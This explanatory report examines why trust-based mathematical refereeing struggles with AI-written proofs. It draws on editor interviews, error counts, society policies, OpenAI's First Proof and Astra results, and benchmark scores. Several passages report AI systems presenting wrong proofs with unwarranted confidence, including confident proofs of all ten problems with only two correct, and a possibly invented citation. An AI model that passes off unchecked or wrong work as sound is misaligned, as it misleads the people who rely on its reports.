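# Why trust-based journal refereeing fails for AI-written mathematical proofs

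## How a mathematics journal checks a proof

Mathematicians call peer review refereeing. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks an outside expert, the referee, whether the results are new, correct and interesting. In most sciences the referee judges a report of work done elsewhere, in a laboratory or a clinic, but a mathematics paper contains the work itself. Its results rest on written arguments, called proofs, which a reader with enough training and patience could confirm by following every line. Few referees do this, and most read some parts closely, accept others because they look plausible, and trust that a competent author got the rest right.

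Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write research-level proofs, so a journal can receive a paper whose argument no person worked out and whose sender cannot explain it. This puts the reliance on the author in doubt. How much that matters depends partly on how well refereeing worked before, and mathematicians disagree about that.

### What a published proof leaves out

A theorem is a statement that mathematicians have proved, and a lemma is a smaller statement that an author proves on the way to a theorem. For example, Euclid's theorem is that there are infinitely many prime numbers. To prove it, we multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one. The resulting number has a prime factor that is not on the list, so no finite list contains all the primes. This proof uses the lemma that every whole number above one has a prime factor. It also skips the step of showing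 that the factor is not on the list, which is true because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. Many readers will have filled in this step without noticing.

Mathematicians deliberately leave steps they consider routine out of research papers. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023) explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that a proof with every detail written out would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. What counts as routine depends on the reader. Phrases like "it is easy to see that" rely on knowledge the author assumes the reader has, and a step that one specialist finds obvious can take another an afternoon to work out. A step that the text does not justify is called a gap. Many gaps are harmless, but some hide an error that invalidates the proof.

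Authors leave out conventions as well as steps. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top journals into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean requires everything to be spelled out, which the published papers often failed to do. Some never mentioned that a set had to be measurable (roughly, that it has a well-defined size). Others used a term with more than one definition, such as "Fourier transform", without specifying which one applied. When the team could not work out the intended meaning, they wrote to the papers' authors.

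### From submission to acceptance

The fullest account of what happens to a paper at a journal comes from Greiffenhagen's 95 interviews, 87 with editors of mathematics journals and eight with people who worked for publishers. His interviewees also gave him 120 quick opinions (short expert judgments of a paper's importance), 100 technical reports and 50 emails. He had no access to any journal's archive, so he saw only the documents people chose to share. The sample leans toward the top of the profession. A companion article, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), counts 111 journals that the editors had worked for, 70 of them in the top quarter of a standard ranking. His evidence is therefore mostly what experienced editors at good journals say happens, with no direct observation of referees at work.

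The author first submits the paper, now usually through an online system like the one the Annals of Mathematics adopted in August 2026. An editor can reject it without consulting anyone. Editors differ widely in how often they do this. One editor in Greiffenhagen's study rejected 70 or 80 percent of submissions this way, and another rejected about 5 percent.

At the top journals, the next step is the quick opinion. The editor asks one or more senior mathematicians whether the paper would deserve publication, assuming its proofs are correct. The expert reads the introduction, skims the rest and replies informally. One editor expected this to take between one and five minutes, and another thought half an hour was enough to get a good idea of a paper's significance. Journals began working this way in the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the supply of experts. Before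 then, a paper could sit with a referee for months or years before the journal decided it was sound but not exciting enough. Quick opinions avoid that wait, but they also mean that a paper can get through the most selective part of the process before anybody has checked its proofs.

Only a paper that passes this stage goes to a technical referee, whose main job is to check that the proof is correct. Editors tend to pick someone younger than the person who gave the quick opinion, partly because senior people refuse the work and partly because younger people are thought to do it better. The person who gave the quick opinion often suggests the referee. Usually there is only one technical referee. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study regard a second as a waste of scarce labor, except for an especially noteworthy result or a paper that draws on several subfields.

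His interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes roughly eight to ten hours on average, compared with the two to six hours reported in studies of other disciplines. Some papers take far longer. One interviewee said 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Still, the average amounts to one or two working days for an argument that may have taken its author a year or more.

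The referee normally knows who wrote the paper but remains anonymous to the author. The American Mathematical Society's council voted in 2021 to hide the author's identity from the referee as well, and the society is extending this practice across its research journals, according to its *Journal Author Resources*. Many of Greiffenhagen's editors doubted that this could work in mathematics. The fields are small enough for a referee to guess the author, and most papers are already on arXiv, the public server where mathematicians post their work before submitting it to a journal.

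The referee sends back a recommendation, questions, and a list of small corrections that can run to several pages. Referees seldom find a mistake that invalidates the result. Far more often they get stuck at some step and say so, and the author then explains it more fully, repairs the argument or, occasionally, withdraws the paper. This can take two or three rounds before the editor or the editorial board accepts the paper. At some journals, a paper that has received a good quick opinion is almost sure to be accepted if it turns out to be correct, and editors guess its chances at 80 to 90 percent. At others, the chance at that point is still below half, because the technical referee also judges importance. These figures are impressions, since Greiffenhagen could not get statistics.

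Refereeing is slow. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025), a progress report on two of the society's journals, gives the time from submission to acceptance at one of them as 265 days, down from 321. First decisions come much sooner, after a median of 29 days at one journal and 38 at the other, but these fast decisions are presumably largely rejections without a full technical report. If the reading takes ten hours, then a paper that takes 265 days to be accepted is being read for very little of that time.

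### What editors expect of the referee

Editors disagree about how much proof-checking a referee should do. In March 2009, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, nine each from journals they rated as top, middle and lower level (*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, 2010). Thirteen replied. Of the eleven who answered the question about proofs, six thought the referee should check all of them in detail and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that in practice checking some of the proofs would be good enough. The editors also rated a referee's tasks from 1 to 5, giving correctness an average of 4.5 and novelty 4.7.

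On average, the thirteen editors guessed that 52.3 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3 percent among editors of top journals and 42.5 percent among editors of middling ones. The editors allowed about 14 weeks for a report on a 20-page paper, but when the questionnaire asked how many hours of checking they expected, the answers ran from 5 to 80, and many declined to give a number. The percentages are guesses from a tiny sample, but Greiffenhagen's much larger set of interviews points the same way. His editors said they hoped for a line-by-line check but settled for a referee who is confident that the result is right.

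Geist and colleagues tried a second approach, which was to ask how often referees agree. If correctness in mathematics is as objective as people say, two referees of the same paper ought to reach the same verdict more often than they do in other fields. Journals that use one referee can't supply the data, so the study turned to conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, where papers also consist largely of theorems. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

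κ = (F − E) / (1 − E),

where F is the frequency with which two referees agree and E is the frequency one would expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. (The study used a weighted version, in which a near miss, such as "accept" against "borderline", counts as half an agreement.) The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the computer science conferences between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13.

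These numbers alone don't show that mathematical referees can reliably tell a right proof from a wrong one. A verdict mixes correctness with taste, and referees who share a taste will agree whether or not they have checked anything. According to the study, a conference referee in computer science may openly admit to not having checked the details.

### How reliable the refereed literature is

Greiffenhagen heard in his interviews that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty", but nobody claimed that it guarantees a correct paper. Editors trust a refereed paper more than one that exists only on arXiv, and some journals will not accept a paper that depends on a result no journal has accepted yet. But errors mostly come to light after publication, when somebody tries to use a theorem or prove it another way, and quite often that person is the original author. To allow for this, the Clay Mathematics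 Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, pays only after a solution has been in print for two years and has won general acceptance.

Nathanson (2008) is harsher in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*. He believes that most papers in most refereed journals get no real refereeing. In his account, someone reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. He concludes that "the literature is unreliable". He bases this on his own experience and gives no count of such papers.

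Few studies count errors in published mathematics, and most of those don't measure the error rate. Maurice Lecat's 1935 collection lists 500 errors by 330 mathematicians but gives no idea of the rate. Joseph Grcar's 2013 article in the *Notices of the AMS* reports the fraction of papers with a published correction, which is only a lower bound because, as Grcar noted, few errors come to notice that way. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system that flagged errors in 3.6 to 13.6 percent of arXiv papers, depending on the field, but humans did not systematically check the flags.

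The most informative count is a small one by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, a publication that describes papers after they have appeared, and unlike most reviewers he read the papers carefully. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, went through those reviews and found that 28 of them, exactly a third, reported a serious error. In 11 of the 28 the result itself was wrong. In at least two cases a theorem failed because it relied on another paper in which Bergman had already found a mistake. (*Mathematical Reviews* was not alone in meeting this: *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors.)

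There is some reason to doubt the alarming figure of one third. The papers all come from one reader's specialty, ring theory, and were not chosen at random. Lamport also had to decide for himself which mistakes were serious. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and is reassured that he counted 17 errors each time, but he admits that he settled one borderline case to make the second count match the first. Even so, a careful expert often found serious errors in papers that had already passed a referee.

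The work of Browning and colleagues is more encouraging. After they released their 50 *Annals* theorems without proofs, outside teams set AI systems to proving them in Lean, and by October 2, 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of 40. While rewriting the statements, Browning's team found slips in nine of the papers, all trivial or nearly so. One theorem about polynomials of degree *n* is false for *n* = 2 and needed the condition *n* ≥ 3. Another holds for every nonempty set, but the paper left out the word "nonempty". None of the slips affected what the papers were meant to prove.

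This evidence has two limitations. The team chose theorems that were comparatively easy to state in Lean, and took none from the 74 of 207 papers they rated hardest. Also, a formal proof need not follow the published one, so it establishes that the theorem is true, but the argument the referee approved may still contain a hole.

That second point also helps reconcile the encouraging evidence with the discouraging evidence. In Lamport's count, 28 of 84 papers had something seriously wrong, but in 17 of those the fault lay in the proof and Bergman did not report the result as false. One of Greiffenhagen's editors had withdrawn his own paper from a leading journal after finding, at the proof-reading stage, a fatal mistake that the referee had missed. Two years later someone else proved the same result. Published theorems seem to be more reliable than published proofs. A likely reason is that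 a good mathematician's belief in a theorem also rests on worked examples, neighboring results and a feel for what the methods can do, so the theorem tends to be true even when the written proof has an error. If so, some of the literature's reliability comes from its authors rather than from refereeing.

### AI-written proofs

A language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of existing text, that produces new text one small piece at a time. For hard problems, people almost always run the model inside a harness, which is software that sends it prompts, gives it tools such as a calculator or a proof checker, and feeds its earlier output back to it for another attempt. The result depends on both the model and the harness, so the public scoreboard for the *Annals* theorems has entries such as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", which name the harness and then the model.

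In this report, an AI-written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose whose argument came mainly from a language model. The submitter is the person or company that sends the proof to a journal or makes it public. A reader has to check a prose proof, whereas a computer can check a proof in Lean without anyone having to understand the argument or trust its author.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, observes that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. In human papers, careless writing can warn referees of possible errors. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described noticing that a write-up had suddenly become careless and wanting every word checked from there on. Fluent AI-written text lacks that warning. This does not mean that AI-written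 mathematics is generally wrong, and *K2-Horizon* cites a recent AI-assisted proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow that came with a Lean version.

Even small oddities are harder to interpret in an AI-written proof, because there is no human author to explain them by email. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports a single reader's audit of eight AI-written proofs, far too few to give an error rate. One citation had the wrong initial for the mathematician Ravenel, and the auditor could not tell whether the model had miscopied the name, meant a different person or made the reference up.

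Refereeing, as the editors describe it, relies on four conventions that all assume a human author. The author vouches for the result, which means declaring the proof correct after checking it and accepting the blame if it is wrong. How closely the proof is checked depends on the author's track record, meaning past results and how well they have held up. The referee judges the whole proof by a few key steps that the result depends on and that an expert would not expect to be routine. A referee who gets stuck can ask the author.

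## The author's responsibility for correctness

All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for a paper's correctness. One said this was because the author knows the substance of the paper far better than anyone else. An editor had heard junior mathematicians say they were nervous about building on their own new result until a journal accepted it, and had little patience with this: "if you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?"

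The convention is old. According to the historian John Burnham, whom Greiffenhagen cites, the greatest change in nineteenth-century scientific publishing was that journals largely stopped printing anonymous contributions, so a named person answered for each claim. The convention also affects how hard referees work. One of Greiffenhagen's editors asked why anyone should go to much effort when the risk of a flaw rests with the author. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician who, when asked to referee a 50-page paper by somebody famous, tended to believe it, reasoning that "he's publishing it, not I". Referees still bear some responsibility, though. Another editor put the author's share at 100 percent and the referee's at 85, knowing that the total exceeded 100.

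### What the societies require

Professional societies have written down the convention that authors are responsible for correctness. The European Mathematical Society, in its *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025), tells authors to take care that their mathematics is correct, to declare any use of AI and to take full responsibility for the content. Referees should try to validate the paper too, but "final responsibility for the published work lies with the authors". The American Mathematical Society, in its *Ethical Guidelines* (2005), asks authors to correct or withdraw erroneous work promptly, and not to claim a result before they are reasonably certain of it. It gives editors more responsibility than the European code does. Editors should accept a paper only if they are "reasonably certain the paper is correct", and they bear full scientific responsibility for their journals.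 The society adds that it cannot enforce these guidelines.

When language models arrived, the societies kept authors responsible for correctness and did not let them pass that responsibility to an AI tool. The London Mathematical Society, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot be accountable for the work. It tells authors to check their article's accuracy before submission, especially if they used such tools, and to declare any use in constructing or verifying proofs. The American Mathematical Society, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted a similar statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics, also requires humans to take responsibility.

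In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that anyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated. Authors whose papers contain references invented by a model face an arXiv ban of up to a year, as Futurism reported in *Check Your Work* (2026). Dietterich reasoned that if the authors plainly did not check the model's output, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper.

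Rules that make authors responsible for correctness ensure that someone is accountable for errors, but they help referees less. A referee relies on the author's word because the author knows the paper best. A mathematical society can make submitters responsible for proofs they do not understand, but their word is then poor evidence that the proofs are correct.

### Three parts of vouching

When a mathematician vouches for a proof, a referee can normally assume that the author understands the argument, has checked it, and will lose standing if it is wrong. The author's understanding and checking make their assurance credible. The risk to their reputation, which Greiffenhagen's sources consider serious, gives them a reason to check properly.

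Human authors often don't check everything their proofs rely on. Geist and colleagues describe what the philosopher Don Fallis calls an untraversed gap, where the author has never directly verified that one step follows from the one before. Mathematicians sometimes find such gaps acceptable. Authors also cite theorems whose proofs they have not read. Thomas Hales wondered whether he could cite a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren on the strength of the author's and editors' reputations, since he thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year.

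In very large projects, no single person understands the whole. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Many mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to thousands of pages. Even they believe it contains many errors, but they expect that experts could fix them without substantial new mathematics. An AI-written proof should therefore not have to meet a standard of complete understanding and checking that human proofs do not meet.

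A language model on its own cannot vouch in this sense. Whether it understands its proofs is disputed. Tanswell and Berg have some sympathy for the view that a written proof reports on an activity somebody planned and carried out, and that a model's "we need to show" has no such plan behind it. They don't base their argument on this view, because a mathematician could reasonably ask why intentions matter if the proof is correct. Checking is less of a problem in principle, since a harness can have a model go over its own output many times. But a model has no career or reputation that it cares about losing. A reader commenting on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post by the mathematician Michael Harris on Silicon Reckoner, argued that accountability means something only if it can make a difference to whoever is accountable, and that it makes no difference to software.

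A submitter who understands an AI-written proof can vouch for it almost as a human author would. But someone who has spent a year on an argument also knows which steps were hard and which shortcuts failed. A submitter who received the proof finished knows only what they learned from reading it, which puts them roughly in the position of a very thorough referee.

Tanswell and Berg think the situation is worse than this. They borrow "reverse centaur", Cory Doctorow's term for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a human watches for mistakes. People are bad at staying alert for rare, unpredictable errors. Mathematicians have also learned to read by looking for the mistakes that other mathematicians make, and a model can go wrong in a routine passage where no competent human would. If this is right, checking gets harder as models improve, because errors become rarer and the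 reader's attention slackens. But fewer errors also mean less for the reader to miss. A paper checked this way could be more or less likely to be wrong, depending on which effect is larger, and Tanswell and Berg measure neither. They acknowledge that their claim about human error-detection is empirical and too general to test directly.

A submitter who does not understand a proof can offer only their reputation as assurance that it is correct. Even professional mathematicians can be in this position. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had not mastered the AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis he released in November 2026, though a computer had checked every step. Without such a check, the submitter is relying on the model to be right. The threat of disgrace might deter an established professor from taking that risk, but it means little to somebody with no reputation in mathematics.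 Disgrace also comes only after a false claim is exposed, and the referee has to decide before then whether to believe the proof.

A company is harder to classify. It can hire people who understand the proof and pay others to check it, and it has a reputation to protect. But that reputation depends on much besides mathematics, and the company may gain more from a correct proof of a famous conjecture than it loses from a wrong one. OpenAI has faced this situation several times.

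### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had found but kept private. They wanted to test AI systems on problems whose solutions were not in any training data. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) give the questions in *First Proof*, with the official solutions and comments they posted on February 13. This first round had no formal grading, so anyone who announced a solution had to judge it without an official mark.

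OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten problems and published its attempts at the start of February 14, Pacific time. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), released six days later, describes the process. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. They passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after getting feedback from experts. For some problems, they made several attempts and picked the best by human judgment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the effort a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology left a lot to be desired, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

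OpenAI at first believed that its answer to problem 2 was likely correct. By February 20, after reading the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians, it believed the answer was wrong. It thought at least five other answers, to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had "a high chance of being correct", and several more were still under review. OpenAI did not explain what the error was or why its checks had missed it.

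OpenAI probably understood some of the ten proofs better than others. One of its researchers, James R. Lee, wrote that the team was particularly pleased with the solutions to problems 4 and 6 because many of its members knew those fields, which suggests that they knew some of the others less well. Two AI systems, the staff and outside experts all helped check the proofs, though perhaps not for every problem, and the company was still wrong about problem 2. The most decisive check seems to have come from the official solutions, which an ordinary journal submission does not have.

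The company did correct itself within a week, as any author should under the American society's guidelines. It also broke no convention, since it presented the proofs as attempts and the challenge had invited attempts. But saying that a proof has a high chance of being correct is weaker than vouching for it. Greiffenhagen notes that the mathematician Paul Halmos complained of authors who treat referees as "an error-catching service", and here the mathematical community provided that service to a company. The mistake seems to have done OpenAI little harm, since eWeek's headline was about the five problems the company had apparently solved.

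First Proof has since given AI developers, who want a good score, a reason to have their systems withhold doubtful answers. In its third batch, released on October 14, 2026, thirty experts judged five systems on ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains that a wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank answer or an openly partial result scored zero. The penalty substitutes for the damage to reputation that a human author would risk, and it accounts for the time an expert loses reading a wrong proof. Journals have no comparable way to penalize a bad submission.

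### A company that takes responsibility

OpenAI has handled its later results more like a conventional author. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It published the result with comments from outside experts, including the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. These experts supplied part of what an author normally would, since they understood the mathematics and put their reputations in the field at some risk by praising the proof in public.

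In August OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by a model called Astra, with a Lean proof for each. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credited the arguments to its system and wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Its staff had prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help.

The complaints that followed were mostly about credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which the manuscript presented as its own. He called this research misconduct. Another result, about infinite groups, combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI's announcement had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge blamed the company's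 publicity and thought its mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier work properly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports all this. OpenAI changed the wording and said it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

The dispute shows that an author is responsible for more than correctness. Both societies' rules also require authors to credit earlier work, and a Lean proof doesn't help with that. A submitter who has checked only that the argument holds may not know whose idea a step was, while someone who has worked in the field for years usually will.

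Harris objected to the arrangement itself. He quoted one of the Leiden Declaration's authors, who found it clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit. He also pointed out that the arrangement conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, which require every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. Under those rules, neither Astra nor OpenAI could be an author, and employees who only prepared the manuscript might not qualify either.

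One of Harris's readers proposed listing the AI as a co-author and leaving all the responsibility with the humans. Another wanted credit and blame to go to the same party, so that a company that takes credit for its system's successes also accepts liability for its failures. For a referee, credit matters less than whether an identifiable person has understood and checked the proof. A company's promise to take responsibility could mean that specialists spent months on the proof, or only that the legal department approved the wording of the promise.

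### Can a model's proof count as testimony?

Philosophers call it testimony when we believe something because somebody told us. Mathematicians rely on testimony when they cite a theorem without checking its proof, and referees rely on it for every step they skip. John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that modern research would be impossible without testimony, since no one person can gather or check all the evidence. On his account, we trust the speaker's character as well as their expertise, because the speaker has to be truthful, competent, conscientious, and realistic about the limits of what they know.

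A model may well be competent, but it is less clear that a model can be truthful or conscientious, since we normally use these words for someone who could have chosen to lie or cut corners. Current models also have a poor record of recognizing their limits. When the First Proof team tried public models on its first ten problems, the models produced a confident proof of every one, but only two were correct.

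How much this matters depends on one's view of testimony. Geist and colleagues distinguish reductionists, who want positive reasons to believe a speaker, from anti-reductionists, who accept what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. An anti-reductionist referee can give an unknown human author the benefit of the doubt, because people mostly tell the truth about simple matters in ordinary life. A proof from a model that often presents false claims as certain doesn't deserve the same default. A reductionist would ask for evidence of reliability for both the human and the model.

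The editors' accounts make clear that few referees consider every step of a proof. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran holds that a proof should be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. A referee who did this would avoid the whole problem, because they would not need anyone's testimony.

Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's proof can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable models become. They start from the fact that mathematicians do not treat high reliability as proof. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large number is prime by running a calculation with randomly chosen values. A prime always passes. A number that is not prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing *k* independent rounds is at most

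(1/4)^*k*,

which for 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. Many published proofs are surely less reliable than that, yet mathematicians do not regard a number's passing the test as a proof that it is prime.

They then argue that trust in a model can only be of this probabilistic kind. Developers train a model on a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, imagined an operation called "quus" that agrees with addition until the numbers get larger than anyone has used, and then gives different answers. A model might have learned a similar rule, such as one that treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, and no amount of past success would rule this out.

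An obvious objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that humans share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way, whereas models already behave strangely and unpredictably. This reply weakens their claim that the argument holds no matter how reliable models become. If models stopped behaving strangely, most of the evidence that they differ from us in this respect would be gone, leaving only the fact that they are built differently.

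They also concede that a proof might count, regardless of who wrote it, if a human has properly checked it. But they consider such checking "largely a mirage" for proofs of considerable complexity, for the same reasons they give in the reverse centaur argument. The word "never" therefore depends on a practical claim about how well people read proofs. To establish that claim, they would have to show that experts miss errors substantially more often in AI-written proofs than in human ones. They would also have to show that quus-like errors occur in research-level work, not just that they are possible, since human authors can make errors too.

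On the opposing view, people can trust a reliable instrument, such as a calculator, without asking whether it is honest. Mathematicians had a version of this argument after 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof and that the result therefore rested partly on an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in 1980 that traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that the people involved calculated correctly. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem. Anyone still in doubt could run the calculation on a different machine, or translate the whole proof into a form that a computer could check, as Georges Gonthier later did.

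A language model is only partly comparable to Appel and Haken's program, which carried out a specified search using code that another programmer could inspect or reimplement. A model writing a proof follows no procedure specified in that way, and running it again may produce a different argument. Anyone who defends treating the model as an instrument therefore needs to know how often it is wrong on problems like the one under review, and needs some assurance that its errors are not concentrated in passages a referee is likely to skip.

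Journals might be satisfied with less than Tanswell and Berg demand. The American Mathematical Society asks an editor to be reasonably certain, and an AI system whose reliability had been measured well could provide that certainty without understanding or caring about anything. That would not provide the insight into why a theorem is true that mathematicians also want, but a referee who reads the key steps could still look for it. Reliability is hard to measure because a research paper usually reports a result that nobody knew beforehand, so there is no known answer to check it against. First Proof gets around this by using problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. In its second batch, experts refereed 39 submissions from four systems. These covered only ten problems, so they support at most a rough error rate for research mathematics as a whole, and almost no conclusion about a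 particular field.

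## Using the author's record to decide how much to check

Referees cannot read everything closely, so they read some authors more closely than others. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study said so openly, and one defended it as necessary. This editor reasoned that an author with a long run of interesting papers may have made a mistake in the latest one, but the paper would probably still be of some interest. If referees were as strict with everyone as they are with a new PhD, the editor said, "the process would break down".

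With an unknown author, the referee also asks whether the methods in the paper look strong enough to prove such a statement. Well-known authors get the benefit of the doubt only in the areas where they made their names, and a referee reads more slowly when one of them writes on another subject. Carelessness counts against an author for a long time. The expert who gives a quick opinion may mention that the author has had "correctness issues in the past". In one quick opinion that Greiffenhagen collected, the expert advised the editor to find out whether a possible referee was more careful as a referee than as an author.

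### Errors that survived because readers trusted the author

A good reputation can also keep a mistake from being found. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, the Fields medalist Voevodsky (2014) describes two of his own errors that lasted for years. One was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the foundation of a new theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published a corrected argument in 2006.

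He concluded that this happened because hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and is "hard to check and looks similar to arguments known to be correct".

The other error was in a 1989 paper he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the paper's main result was false. Simpson had not found the faulty step, so readers could not tell which of the two papers was mistaken. Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians stopped relying on the result, but nobody pressed the authors about it, and Voevodsky believed it until 2013.

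Two errors by one mathematician don't show how common such cases are. But one of Greiffenhagen's editors described the same pattern, in which a very good mathematician writes a long technical proof of something everybody believes, and the proof is wrong in a deep and subtle way. A mathematician with a good record is less likely to make an error, but the record also makes readers less likely to find one.

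### How much a good record is worth

A made-up example shows how much of a journal's reliability can come from its authors. Let *p* be the probability that a submission is correct before anyone reads it, and let *d* be the probability that the referee catches a wrong one. Suppose that correct papers always pass. The accepted papers are then the correct ones, which make up a share *p* of all submissions, plus the wrong ones that the referee missed, which make up a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). So the probability that an accepted paper is correct is

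*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If authors who are right 95 percent of the time (*p* = 0.95) submit 1,000 papers, 50 of the papers are wrong. Referees who catch half of the wrong papers (*d* = 0.5) accept the other 25, along with the 950 correct ones. An accepted paper is then correct with probability 0.97, even though the referees missed half of the wrong papers.

If the same referees read 1,000 papers of which only half are correct, they accept 250 wrong papers along with the 500 correct ones, and the probability that an accepted paper is correct falls to 0.67. To bring it back to 0.97, they could miss only about 13 of the 500 wrong papers, which means a *d* of about 0.97.

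The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds. Refereeing multiplies the odds that a paper is correct by 1/(1 − *d*), so a referee who catches half of the wrong papers (*d* = 0.5) doubles those odds. That turns odds of 19 to 1 into 38 to 1, but even odds into only 2 to 1. Busy referees check known authors less because doing so catches fewer errors. In a thousand papers, the same referee catches five wrong ones if 99 percent of the papers are correct, and 250 if half are.

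When *p* is very low, even excellent refereeing is not enough. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the reviewer declined to look for an error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and this one was very unlikely to be the exception. If one such claim in a hundred were correct, a referee who caught 97 percent of the wrong ones would still pass about three wrong papers for every correct one. The reviewer suggested that Fukui write the proof in Lean, and when he did, he found a step he had not proved.

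Nobody knows the true *p* for human authors, and 0.95 may be too generous. In Lamport's count of Bergman's reviews, two thirds of the published papers had no serious error. If the referees of those papers had caught half of the wrong ones, only about half of the submissions would have been correct, which is the pessimistic case above. If only papers with false results count as wrong, *p* is about 0.77. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it is a reason not to assume that human authors are nearly always right when comparing AI-written proofs with theirs.

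### What *p* should be for a model

The best public evidence comes from First Proof's third batch. First Proof (2026) ran the five systems between October 2 and 5, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. The experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its score averaged at least 0.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models that each system ran on.

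| System | Built by | Models used | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | academic team | GPT-6 Astra and four others, from three companies | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's nine correct answers on ten problems are too little evidence for a referee to use 0.9 as *p* for its proofs. With *d* = 0.5, that value would give an accepted proof a 0.95 probability of being correct. But even if the ten problems were a random sample of research mathematics, nine correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 percent to over 99 percent, which puts the probability for an accepted proof anywhere between 0.71 and almost 1. The sample was also not random, since every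 problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. An author who attacks an open problem does not know whether a short proof exists, or any proof at all.

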